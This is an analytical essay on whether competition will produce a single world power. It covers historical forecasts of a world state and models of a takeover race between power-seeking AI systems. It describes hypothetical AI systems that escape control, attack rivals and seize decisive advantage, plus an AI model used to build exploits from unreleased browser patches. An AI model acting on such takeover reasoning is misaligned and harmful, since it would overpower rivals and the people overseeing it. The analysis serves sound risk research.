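The experiment refutes the claim that competition in a simple, uniform environment must end with one winner. It does not show that diversity always survives, because many lineages disappeared from those flasks. Applying the result to states takes more care, because states can do things that bacteria can't, such as deciding to wipe out a rival, copying the leader's weapons or forming an alliance against it. If copying and alliances grow stronger as the leader grows, they work like the formula above. If each conquest instead pays for a bigger army, the leader's advantage increases with its share and exclusion becomes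 more likely.

### Counting independent powers

In *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, a 2005 lecture, Carneiro argues that societies absorb one another where the losers of wars cannot move away. He compares the Kuikuru of central Brazil, who lived in one independent village of about 145 people, with the Inca, who had an empire of some ten million. Kuikuru farming yielded more per unit of land or labour, so a food surplus could not be enough to produce a state. Villages fought in both regions, but the losers in Amazonia could clear new forest elsewhere, while those in the coastal valleys of Peru, with desert on both sides, had to stay and submit. Victorious villages there grew into chiefdoms, and the chiefdoms that won later wars became kingdoms.

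On this theory, the whole Earth is now like a Peruvian valley, because a defeated country has nowhere to go. This gives us reason to expect further mergers as long as countries keep conquering one another, but fewer if people ever settle widely in space.

Carneiro estimates that the number of independent political units peaked at about half a million around 1500 BC and had fallen to 193 by the time of his lecture. He calls the trend toward a world state irresistible, but these two figures fit almost any date for its arrival. If the number kept falling at the same average percentage rate, about 0.22 percent a year, it would reach one around the year 4350. At a constant loss of about 143 units a year, the average over the same period, it would have reached one in 2006. In 1978, Carneiro projected a date of about 2300. For the number to fall from 193 to one by then, it would have to drop by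 1.8 percent a year, eight times the average rate so far. In an interview published with the lecture, he said only that a world state would take hundreds of years, or maybe thousands.

A simple count also gives Tuvalu the same weight as China. The political scientist Rein Taagepera avoids this by using an effective number of states, which depends mainly on the largest:

N = A² / (A₁² + A₂² + A₃² + …)

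A is the total land area and A₁, A₂ and so on are the areas of the individual states. If four states hold 45, 29, 21 and 5 percent of the land, N is 3.0, as it would be for three equal states. One can do the same with population. Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, measured areas in historical atlases and found that over 5,000 years the effective number fell from close to a million to 24 by area, and from about a thousand to 15 by population. For area, the best-fitting curve is

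N = 1300 × e^(−0.0019t)

where t is the year AD. It reaches one at t = ln 1300 / 0.0019, or about 3800. The equivalent curve for population reaches one around 4300.

The curve accounts for 90 percent of the variation in the area figures (on a logarithmic scale), but any steadily falling curve would fit fairly well when the quantity drops from a million to 24. The starting figure is also a rough estimate. Taagepera imagines the world of about 3200 BC divided into patches of 100 square kilometres with ten people each, and he accepts that the true number could have been ten times smaller. Later figures stray from the curve by up to a factor of ten. A parallel curve ten times lower reaches a value of 1 around 2600, and a curve ten times higher reaches it around 5000, so the date is uncertain by some 2,400 years despite the good fit.

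### Dates for a world state

Other researchers have made the same kind of projection. The anthropologist Raoul Naroll estimated an even chance of a world state by 2200, and Louis Marano extrapolated the growth of the largest empire's area until it covered all the land. In *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data*, Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004) coded 289 archaeological traditions for political integration and fitted a quadratic curve to 12,000 years of data. Taagepera returned to the subject in a book with Miroslav Nemčok. *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) updates the effective numbers, and *How Top States Have Become Larger* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) uses only the largest state.

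| Forecast | Quantity extended into the future | Date of a single world state |
|---|---|---|
| Naroll, 1967 | Size of empires | Even chance by 2200 |
| Carneiro, 1978 | Number of independent units | About 2300 |
| Marano, 1973 | Area of the largest empire | About 3500 |
| Taagepera | Effective number, by area | About 3800 |
| Taagepera | Effective number, by population | About 4300 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok | Effective number, by area | About 3700 |
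| Taagepera and Nemčok | Effective number, by population | About 5000 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok | Area of the largest state | About 4400 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok | Largest share of world population | About 5300 |
| Peregrine and colleagues | Political integration | By 5000 |

The forecasters studied much the same history, but their dates span more than 3,000 years. Naroll's early date depended on the assumption that some state would always be at least as large as the Soviet Union, which broke up 24 years after his forecast. Taagepera and Nemčok warn that projections are not predictions, but they think the record makes a world state highly unlikely much before the year 3000.

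The starting date matters as much as the choice of curve. Measured by population, the effective number had already fallen to about 5 by AD 100, when Han China and Rome were both near their height. It was about 5 again after 1800 and had risen to 15 by 1995. The record therefore shows a long decline if it starts in 3000 BC, but no trend over almost 1,900 years if it starts in AD 100. Much of the recent rise is due to China, whose territory's share of the world's people fell from 37 percent in 1800 to 21 percent in 1995.

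The share held by the largest state has fallen too. The British Empire covered 26 percent of the world's land in 1925, while Russia, now the largest country, covers about 13 percent. Over the same period the effective number by area rose from 9 to 24. Yet Taagepera's curve gives about 29 for 1995, so after decolonisation and the Soviet collapse the world was still slightly more concentrated than the long-run trend implied. A believer in the trend can fairly call the twentieth century a fluctuation, but then a hundred years of movement away from concentration doesn't count against the forecast.

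There are specific reasons to think that states have stopped growing. Taagepera notes that record-breaking empires gained much of their area from nearly empty land, such as the Asian steppe, the Australian desert and the Canadian tundra. Only Antarctica is left, so any new record would require taking land from other states. Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, a political scientist who reviewed Taagepera and Nemčok's book, wishes it had discussed the norm against conquest that took hold after 1945. He writes that, apart from a few mergers, no large state has grown substantially since then, and he thinks further splits are more likely than big expansions.

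*Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* replies that the many small states created by decolonisation only mask the older trend, which is still visible in the growth of international organisations and in the succession of leading powers from the Dutch to the British to the Americans, each larger than the last. This may be right about influence over other governments, but influence is a different quantity from territory. Anyone who switches to a new measure when the old one stops rising can claim indefinitely that the trend continues.

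### War and the missing enemy

An extrapolation is more credible if we know what drives the trend. In *Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies*, Turchin and Gavrilets (2009) argue that large states grew because bigger and better organised societies defeated the others in war. They expect the largest states to have formed where war was most intense, and their clearest case is the borders between farmers and steppe nomads. Of 65 empires that covered more than a million square kilometres before 1800, over 90 percent arose in or beside the dry belt that runs from the Sahara to the Gobi. Thirteen of China's fourteen unifications began in the north, near the steppe.

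In their simulation, villages on a map of hexagons conquer their neighbours, collect tribute and sometimes rebel. When war is rare, the map keeps alternating between independent villages and small chiefdoms. When war is frequent, societies with six or more layers of authority form, occasionally conquer large parts of the map, and then break up.

Peter Turchin, Thomas Currie and colleagues built a more realistic model in *War, Space, and the Evolution of Old World Complex Societies* (2013). They used a map of Africa and Eurasia on which cavalry and other military technology spread outward from the steppe. In the model, war favoured costly institutions that held large societies together, while mountains protected defenders. The model accounted for 65 percent of the variation in where and when large states appeared between 1500 BC and AD 1500. A version without the spread of military technology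 accounted for only 16 percent.

This is good evidence that war helped to make large states, but it adds little independent support for Taagepera's trend. The blog post *A Correction on Lists of Empires* estimates that 59 of the 65 empires were already in his lists.

If war is the cause, the trend may stop short of one state. A global state would have no obvious external threat to hold it together, so Turchin and Gavrilets conclude that a stable one is unlikely unless people find a new basis for cooperating on that scale. The difficulty is keeping people loyal to such a state, as Alexander's theory of group rivalry also implies. Wendt's argument from recognition avoids this problem because the reason it offers for uniting does not require an enemy. Size does not seem to be the obstacle. In the six historical empires Turchin and Gavrilets examined, rulers needed about one more layer of administration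 for every tenfold increase in population. Early modern France had five layers for ten to twenty million people, so a state of eight billion would need about three more.

### Balance and domination

War between states may also fail to produce even a temporary winner. According to balance-of-power theory, no state dominates its neighbours for long, because the others respond by arming or forming alliances. Modern Europe is the classic example. Charles V, Philip II, Louis XIV, Napoleon, the Kaiser and Hitler all tried to dominate the continent and failed.

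In *The Balance of Power in World History*, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) object that scholars derived balance-of-power theory from Europe and then treated European history as evidence that it holds everywhere. Their book tests the theory on eight cases from outside Europe or from earlier times, including the Assyrian Empire, Greece and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, China before its unification, the Americas before and after Columbus, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. They found that one power regularly came to dominate, and that balanced and unbalanced systems were about equally common. In China, centuries of war between states ended in 221 BC, when Qin conquered its last rival.

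Wilkinson (1999) reached a similar conclusion about East Asia. He classified the distribution of power there at 25-year intervals from 1050 BC to AD 1850 and found no evidence that any one arrangement was normal, whether several powers, a single leading power or a universal empire.

These findings weaken the argument that a singleton cannot form because rivals will always unite to prevent it. The European record also gives that argument less support than it seems to, because states on the edge of the continent or beyond it (first the Ottoman Empire, then Britain, then the United States) helped defeat each attempt to dominate it. A power that already dominated every continent would face no such outsiders. Nobody has ever ruled the world, perhaps partly because, for most of history, every empire had neighbours it had not yet encountered.

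Dominating a region is much less than being a singleton. A leading power may be unable to tax its neighbours or stop them from arming. Experts disagree about whether one power is dominant even today. In 2023 Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued that the United States was still far ahead of every other country. A reply from the Cato Institute used Brooks and Wohlforth's preferred indicators to argue that the period of one dominant power was over, and *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* counts three leading powers: China, Russia and the United States. If the present is this hard to classify, a table of who dominated the ancient world must rest on many debatable judgements.

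### How long large states last

Empires have grown much larger, but they have not become more durable. Taagepera measures an empire's duration as the time it spends at more than half its greatest stable size. The median for large states is 130 years, and it has not changed in 5,000 years. A later chapter from his book with Nemčok, *Growth–Decline Patterns and Durations of Empires*, gives about 180 years for the very largest states and 100 when lesser major states are included, again with no increase over time. States that grew slowly tended to last longer.

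So a forecaster who extends the record of size gets a world state some time in the next few thousand years, while one who extends the record of duration expects it to shrink or break up within a century or two. If half of all large states fall below the threshold every 130 years, the chance that one lasts a thousand years is

0.5^(1000 / 130) ≈ 0.005

or one in two hundred. A thousand years is also short compared with the future that the singleton is supposed to control. Assadi points out that even a world government that lasted a million years would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time that the Earth can support life.

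This calculation treats a world state as one more empire, but it might differ from past empires, which had foreign enemies and could not watch all their subjects. Bostrom thinks that surveillance and other security technology could make a singleton permanent. But the same technology would make the size of past empires a poor guide to when one power could first take control. Anyone who sets aside the record of how long empires lasted because the future will be different has to explain why the record of how they grew still applies.

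## Modelling whether one competitor can defeat the rest

A forecaster who distrusts the historical record can ask directly whether one competitor could defeat all the others. Knowing that they all share an ambition is not enough to answer this, because the outcome also depends on how far ahead the leader is, how fast each competitor grows, how long attack and defence take, and whether the weaker competitors form an alliance.

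Bostrom calls a lead big enough for world domination a decisive strategic advantage. A power may hold back despite having one, or attack by mistake without one. A lead that will vanish in six months is decisive only if its holder can achieve domination by then.

In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues use "dominance doctrine" to mean the prediction that the first to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming superiority. Whether this prediction is right depends largely on what everyone else can do before the leader acts.

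### A race between attack and defence

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a simple model of this race. They posted it online as a draft for comment and do not seem to have published a final version. In the model, two power-seeking AI systems are created one after the other. Each goes through a takeoff, which ends when it is free to pursue its own goals and able to plan an attack or a defence. The leader then prepares an attack, and the laggard prepares a defence. The attack permanently disables the laggard if the laggard's defence is unfinished, and otherwise fails.

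Suppose takeoff lasts equally long for both. Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the leader can strike after the takeoff time plus the attack time. The laggard is safe after the lag time, plus the takeoff time, plus the defence time. The takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, so one power wins when

attack time < lag time + defence time

This favours the leader. If attack and defence each take ten days, a one-day lag is enough for the leader to win.

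Surprisingly, takeoff time makes no difference in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, because a finished defence stops any attacker, however capable. Bostrom had argued that the shape of the takeoff matters. In his example, a project needs nine months to reach the point where its progress speeds up, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead therefore reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival's progress speeds up. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that the shape of the takeoff does matter if greater capability makes an attack more likely to succeed. That assumption seems more realistic, since few defences work equally well against every opponent.

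Nobody knows the three times exactly, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat each as a normal distribution. They give two examples, with standard deviations (SD) in brackets:

| Example | Lag | Attack | Defence | Probability that one power wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lag, quick attack | 60 (SD 3) | 6 (SD 1) | 3 (SD 1) | Nearly 1 |
| Short lag, slow attack | 15 (SD 3) | 30 (SD 3) | 3 (SD 1) | About 0.003 |

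The leader wins if the lag plus the defence time minus the attack time is above zero. In the slow-attack example, the mean of this quantity is 15 + 3 − 30 = −12. If the three times vary independently, their variances add, so the standard deviation is

√(3² + 3² + 1²) = √19 ≈ 4.36

Zero is therefore 12 / 4.36 ≈ 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, and a normally distributed quantity is at least that high about three times in a thousand.

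The result depends heavily on those narrow ranges. If we triple all three standard deviations and keep the means the same, the probability rises from 0.3 percent to about 18 percent. Wider ranges would better reflect our uncertainty, because a standard deviation of 3 on an attack time of 30 implies that we know to within about 10 percent how long an unbuilt system would need to disable another one.

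A forecaster who cannot estimate the times numerically can rank them instead. The leader always wins if either the defence or the lag lasts longer than the attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects the lag to last months and the attack and defence to take days. This person might assign a probability of 0.92 to at least one of those conditions holding, in which case the model implies a probability of at least 0.92 that there will be a single winner.

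The speed of attack and defence also affects how much a lag matters. Suppose attack takes 100 days, defence takes 50, and the lag is 51 days. The leader wins by one day. If the systems had fewer resources, so that attack and defence each took 50% longer, the attack would take 150 days and the laggard would be safe after 126. Conversely, technology that speeds up attack and defence equally makes the same lag more dangerous.

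### When the leader would attack

The basic model makes eight assumptions:

1. The leader never considers defending, and the laggard never considers attacking.
2. The leader attacks as soon as it can, and the laggard defends as soon as it can.
3. Both know which of them is ahead.
4. There are only two of them.
5. An attack succeeds if, and only if, the target has not finished its defence.
6. They interact only once.
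7. Neither knows what the other has decided to do.
8. They cannot avoid conflict by bargaining.

A forecaster who starts from competitive drives should look hardest at the second assumption, because it builds in the motive that such a forecast is supposed to establish. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein replace it with a choice. Let V be the value the leader places on attacking and winning, F the value of attacking and failing, N the value of not attacking, and p its estimate of the probability that an attack would succeed. It attacks if

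p × V + (1 − p) × F > N

When V is 100 and F is 0, a leader that values peace at 60 will attack if p is above 0.6, and one that values it at 95 will attack only if p is above 0.95. If both thought their chance of success was 0.92, only the first would attack.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the leader to attack in almost every case unless failure carries a substantial penalty. They reason that winning is far better for the leader than leaving in place a rival that may interfere with its plans or overtake it. That is plausible for an agent with unlimited aims, but an agent that could get most of what it wanted while others survived would need much better odds of winning before it attacked. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest building AI systems for which total control would be worth little more than sharing power, and penalizing failed attacks, for example through lost trade.

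Letting either side attack or defend changes little, because the laggard rarely gains by attacking when the leader would probably strike first. But if neither knows who is ahead, both become more cautious. With the times from the long-lag example, an attack by the leader almost always works and an attack by the laggard almost never does, so an agent that thinks it equally likely to be either would expect its attack to succeed only about half the time. If it turned out to be the laggard, it would also have spent time attacking that it needed for defence.

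More competitors make a single winner less likely, because the leader has to divide its resources and defeat all of them. If the leader had a 0.92 chance of beating each of five rivals, and the results were independent, its chance of beating them all would be 0.92⁵, or about 0.66. The results probably would not be independent, since a weapon that works against one rival may work against the rest.

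In the model, each rival also defends itself alone, though Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that several might punish a failed attack. If rivals formed a coalition and its most advanced member shared a finished defence, the others would be safe too, however far behind they were. How far the leader was ahead of its nearest rival would then matter more than how far it was ahead of the rest. Past coalitions have stopped some would-be rulers but not others, so the model should include an estimate of how quickly a coalition would form.

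Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that bargaining would prevent conflict. Fighting is wasteful, so rivals who agreed on the likely result could both gain by settling. But each has a reason to misrepresent its strength, and neither can be sure that the other will keep its promises, so a laggard that makes concessions may only strengthen the leader for a later attack. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that both problems are especially likely between humans and AI systems, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure.

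Technology might reduce the first problem. Assadi points out that the United States would find it hard to prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack without revealing something that would help an enemy prevent the retaliation. New cryptographic methods might let a state prove such a claim without disclosing anything else. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend keeping AI systems uncertain about each other's capabilities so that they hesitate to attack, but where bargaining is possible, the same uncertainty can cause a war that neither side wanted.

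### Whether attack is easier than defence

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think it may favour attack, because AI systems might fight through computer networks, where an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. Suppose a system has 100 equally obscure flaws, and each side finds one at random. The chance that both find the same flaw is one in a hundred, so the attacker nearly always gets in. If each side finds 99, the attacker has a 99 percent chance of knowing the one flaw that the defender missed, so the defender can be sure of keeping the attacker out only if it finds all 100.

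That example is too pessimistic in one respect, because some flaws are easier to find than others and both sides will tend to find the easy ones first. The political scientists Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that the advantage can shift from attack to defence as both sides invest more. With AI, searching for flaws might take so little effort that defenders could find nearly all of them.

The defence time in a forecast has to include the time people take to install a repair, as well as the time needed to find the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, describes an experiment with security fixes for the Firefox browser that developers had published but users had not yet received. An AI model used the fixes to work out how to attack six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

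The balance between attack and defence may be very different outside computer networks. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's economic output but far more than a twentieth of its political influence, which Assadi attributes to nuclear weapons and the artillery aimed at Seoul. The more technology favours defence, the larger the economic lead a conqueror would need. If one nuclear power learned to block missiles and the others did not, it might be able to conquer them without any economic lead.

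*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are then enough to deter an attack. As the advantage shifts toward attack, their welfare falls at first and later recovers somewhat. A forecaster therefore can't judge the danger of an arms race from the ease of attack alone.

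### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also become dominant by growing faster than all the others. As a precedent, Assadi cites the industrial revolution, which raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 percent to about 15 percent. He suggests that a similar acceleration might raise a country's share from 15 percent to 95 percent.

A country with 15 percent of world output would need a much bigger acceleration than Britain's to reach 95 percent. The ratio of Britain's output to the rest of the world's rose about 17-fold, from 1:99 to 15:85. The same rise would take a country from 15 percent to about 76 percent, while reaching 95 percent would require a rise of more than 100-fold. Assadi also describes a slower route, in which a country's rivals stagnate. If their output stood still while the country's grew by 2 percent a year, the country would take about 230 years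 to get from 15 percent to 95 percent.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any human job, might speed this up. Today's economies can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers, but an economy with AGI could, by building more computers and robots. Growth might then get faster as the economy gets larger. Forethought uses the formula

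Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time, and k sets the speed. Take two countries with outputs of 2 and 1, and set k at 0.01 per year. After 25 years the larger has three times the output of the smaller. After 40 years it has six times as much, and after 49 years about fifty times. The formula gives infinite output in year 50, so it must stop applying before then, but by that time the smaller country hardly matters.

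Trade weakens the argument because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. If the United States has a quarter of world output, the countries with the other three quarters can form a bloc and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest. It estimates that Britain's share of world output grew eightfold in the industrial revolution, about half of Assadi's figure, and that a similar gain from AI would raise the United States' share to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

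Even a country with 70 percent of world output depends on others for essential goods such as advanced computer chips. Breaking off trade might cut everyone's output to a third for a while. Forethought thinks a country that expected its economy to double every year, or even every week, might accept that loss.

Forethought finds another objection harder to answer, which is that countries that are behind can copy the leader's technology. The Chinese company DeepSeek built a reasoning model by adopting and improving on American training methods. American AI firms would also have strong reasons to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. Forethought therefore expects one country to outgrow the others only if its government makes a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. A small group that had seized power might make that effort, as might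 a bloc of allies acting against authoritarian rivals.

Like Bostrom's hundred conspirators, a bloc might hesitate because the members with just over half of its output could later do to the others what the bloc had done to outsiders. Forethought thinks that a shared ideology might prevent this, and that a single country's government could stop part of the economy from breaking away.

A country could make a temporary economic lead permanent by claiming energy in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country had 90 percent of world output when it became possible to collect the rest, it might claim most of that energy. Its rivals could later match its technology and still have far less energy.

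Forethought also asks whether a single company could outgrow the world. If it had $1 trillion of machinery that could copy itself every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else has. But Forethought's estimate for the doubling time soon after AGI was about a year, which would stretch those nine months to nine years. (A later note on the page says that faster doubling now seems more plausible.)

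Forethought's analysis deliberately leaves out war. Countries that could see themselves becoming irrelevant would have years to threaten or attack the leader, and some have nuclear weapons. The analysis shows how one country might gain an overwhelming economic lead, but whether that lead would be a decisive strategic advantage still depends on the balance between attack and defence.

### Hanson's doubts about a runaway winner

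Hanson expects selection to continue, but he doubts that one AI project will leave everyone else behind. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias, he argued that progress comes mostly from many small improvements made by different people across the economy. A single team would have to outdo all of them combined. Firms and countries also trade with their rivals and copy them, so most of the gains spread. The first regions to farm or to industrialise did well, but they did not take over the whole world economy.

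Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to improve its own design would be unlike any firm or country, because each improvement would make it better at finding the next and it would have little need of outsiders. Assadi makes a similar argument, noting that people can acquire knowledge and skills but cannot redesign their brains. He adds that several countries might go through such an acceleration at nearly the same time, so that none would gain an overwhelming lead.

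In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) also thinks several powers are more likely than one. He argues that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware is slow to expand, and the leading competitors are close together. Diminishing returns would slow a leader down, but they would let its rivals catch up only if they slowed the leader more than the rivals.

The disagreement is mainly about how much a leader can do alone and how well it can keep its methods secret. So far, AI developers have copied one another quickly, as Hanson would expect. But people were doing much of the research then, and people can spread methods when they change jobs or talk to each other. If AI systems took over the secret part of the work, fewer people would know methods that rivals could use.

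### The gap between AI developers in 2026

The leading American developers are very close in capability. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a two-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress. On software engineering alone, Anthropic's model was three points ahead.

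Both companies released newer models in November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon just behind. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which uses a different set of tests, ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first but reports that it is weak at software engineering. The order depends on the test, so neither company has a clear overall lead.

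Open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights, are further behind, and so are Chinese models.

| Comparison | Lag in months | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models behind the best closed ones (Epoch AI) | 3 | October 2025 |
| The same (Epoch AI) | 4 | May 2026 |
| The same, for skill at cyberattacks (AISI) | 4 to 7 | July 2026 |
| The same, for skill at cyberattacks (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 | October 2026 |
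| Chinese models behind American ones (Epoch AI) | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | 2023 to about the end of 2025 |

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that open-weight models' lag in cyberattack skill had narrowed from between 6 and 10 months in 2025. These estimates are rough. Epoch AI equates its estimate of a four-month lag in May with 8 index points, but at 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months.

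Suppose an attack would take 180 days and a defence 60. With a lag of 50 days, roughly the gap between the two leading American companies, the laggard would be safe after 110 days, before the attack could succeed, and several powers would survive. With a lag of 210 days, the average gap that Epoch AI found between American and Chinese models, the laggard would need 270 days, and the leader would win. A forecaster therefore has to decide first whether the competitors are companies or countries. OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals in the market, but their government might direct both in a war.

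There are further reasons not to treat a gap between products as a military lead. A developer may have stronger models that it has not released. Test scores may be a poor guide to practical work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard expected of an employee. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders. Conquering a country would also take weapons, factories and soldiers or robots, which a better model cannot produce immediately. A technical lead also does not give a company political authority, and its government could regulate it, take it over or force it to share its models.

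Some of these considerations make the leader look weaker than the scores suggest, but its advantage can also grow while its lead in months stays the same. When scores rise by 14 points a year, a four-month lead is a gap of about 5 points. If AI began to improve ten times as fast, the gap would be about 47 points.

A lag can also help defenders. AISI treats the months before open-weight models catch up as time for people with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the lag helps only the attacker because they assume the leader wants to attack. If the leader wanted to protect others, its lead would give them time to prepare.

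### Where evolved motives make a difference

The probability that one power wins by force is the probability that the leader attacks times the probability that the attack succeeds. In the long-lag example, success is almost certain, so the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the leader wants to attack. In the slow-attack example, even a leader that was certain to attack would win only about three times in a thousand. Evidence about motives is therefore most useful when someone already has, or nearly has, a decisive strategic advantage.

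For human leaders, evolutionary reasoning can help estimate the first probability. The Hawk-Dove game and Johnson and Thayer's theory both suggest that people are more willing to attack when they stand to lose little. If so, the two probabilities rise together, and a forecaster who estimates them separately may underestimate the danger. For an artificial leader, the relevant motives are those it acquired from training, instructions and later selection.

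Evolutionary reasoning can also help predict whether rivals will unite. The foragers Boehm described built up their resistance in stages, and a six-day attack would leave no time for that. A country that outgrew the others over ten years would give them plenty of warning. Resentment of domination is therefore a better reason to expect resistance to slow economic dominance than to a sudden attack.

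Forecasters have to rely on engineers, economists and intelligence agencies for the lag, the attack and defence times, the growth rates and the speed at which technology spreads, because studies of ancestral drives cannot supply them. These values change much faster than human nature does. For example, Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones rose from three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026.

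## Judging the argument that selection makes a singleton necessary

In his 2004 paper on human evolution, Bostrom described a danger and argued that, if it arose, only a singleton could avert it. A forecaster who wants to use his argument has to ask whether anything else could avert the danger, and whether needing a singleton makes one any more likely. A large enough technical lead could also produce a singleton even if the world didn't need one.

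### The argument in five steps

1. Competition among future agents may favour those that lack what we value, such as consciousness or time for anything but work.
2. Nobody can reliably prevent such agents from arising.
3. What we value will therefore last only if someone changes the terms of competition, so that agents with these qualities can hold their own in at least part of the economy.
4. A local power that does this will grow more slowly than rivals that do not, and will eventually lose its influence or drop the policy.
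5. So if competition does favour the agents that lack what we value, only a power without rivals can protect those qualities in the long run.

The conclusion is conditional. Bostrom says plainly that we do not know whether competition would lead to such a future by default.

He gives two reasons for the second step. Even perfectly copied agents can change later, for instance by combining parts of different minds, and preventing this might require a society that allowed no experiments. Also, some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure if it helped them to spread, so the unwanted type may already exist.

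Changing the terms of competition could mean taxing minds that outsource their functions and subsidising those that stay whole. Suppose a country's wealth is split equally between the two kinds, and the outsourcers earn 5 percent a year while the whole minds earn 3 percent. If the country takes one percentage point from the outsourcers and gives it to the whole minds, both grow at 4 percent and neither displaces the other. But a rival country made up entirely of outsourcers would grow at 5 percent. If the two countries began with equal wealth and the gap stayed at one percentage point, the taxing country's share of their combined wealth would fall to 1 percent in about 460 years.

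Bostrom doubts that people who value whole minds would preserve enough of them through voluntary payments, without a tax. The more productive agents might steal from the others or lobby for laws that favour themselves. People who value whole minds might have descendants who don't. And if a million people want such minds to exist in the distant future, each can see that their own contribution will hardly matter, and may spend the money on something else.

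The spread of farming, Assadi's main example of an unchosen future, is a historical precedent for the fourth step. Farmers got more food from each piece of land than foragers did, so their populations grew and they tended to win fights over territory. But early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than foragers. A band that preferred to forage could do so only until farmers wanted its land. Almost everyone ended up farming, though few people would probably have chosen that for the world.

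Modern states are a counterexample. Many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which Assadi thinks makes them less competitive, yet their rivals have not displaced them. Like Hanson, who calls the present a "dream time", he suspects that the freedom to keep such policies is temporary. Technology now changes too quickly for selection to settle which institutions suit it best. If growth and invention slow down, uncompetitive policies may become harder to keep. How soon they would fail depends on how much growth they give up. A state that gave up a hundredth of a percentage point of annual growth would take about 46,000 years to fall to 1 percent of the size of a rival that started equal.

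### From necessary to likely

A drought makes rain necessary for the harvest, but it does not make rain more likely. In the same way, even a sound argument that we need a singleton is no reason to expect one unless the need helps to bring it about. If N means that a singleton is necessary and S that one forms, then

P(S) = P(N) × P(S | N) + P(not N) × P(S | not N)

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a singleton is needed, and that this need, if real, would raise the probability of one emerging from 40% to 50%. The forecaster's overall probability is then 45%. Bostrom's argument adds only five percentage points of that, and the other forty must rest on other grounds, such as the historical trend or the chance of a decisive technical lead.

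The need for a singleton could most obviously have an effect if people foresaw it. In his 2005 paper on singletons, Bostrom suggests that support could grow as global coordination problems become more prominent. But in the earlier paper he also points out that foresight can make things worse. Powers that expect to be ruined by policies that make them less competitive may abandon those policies early, so the losses would come before selection had any effect. The agents who profit most from unrestricted competition would also have the most money to spend on opposing a world authority. And people who saw the danger of competition clearly might still resist a singleton because they thought it more dangerous.

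A catastrophe might persuade them. Bostrom cites the League of Nations and the United Nations, which both followed world wars, as evidence that disasters create support for global institutions. But that support was limited, since neither body could tax its members or stop a great power from arming. The Baruch Plan failed within a year or so of the most destructive war in history. The analogy is weaker still for the danger Bostrom has in mind, because minds gradually losing their interest in music would not shock people as a war does. A world authority founded to control weapons might later regulate evolution too, but that would be a separate decision.

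The remaining possibility is a war that ends in a permanent alliance. Bostrom expects that coalitions in such a war would mix agents we would value with others, and would compete for the support of anyone still uncommitted. If technology let agents bind themselves permanently to an alliance and prove that they had done so, some of the agents we value might negotiate good terms with the eventual winners, who could not then betray them. Such an alliance, able to enforce basic laws on all its members, would be a singleton.

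This could happen without anyone intending to control evolution, but it would take a lot of luck. The agents we value, who are by assumption less productive, must have something to offer at the right moment, and the war must not kill everybody. The story also has a minor problem. States often fight when they cannot trust each other's promises, so rivals who could make unbreakable promises would have less reason to fight. Bostrom calls the war a costly and risky detour, and would rather create the singleton directly.

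### Three ways to keep a choice

Assadi disputes that a singleton is the only remedy. He thinks strong coordination among several powers, or a strong advantage of defence over attack, might work as well as a world government.

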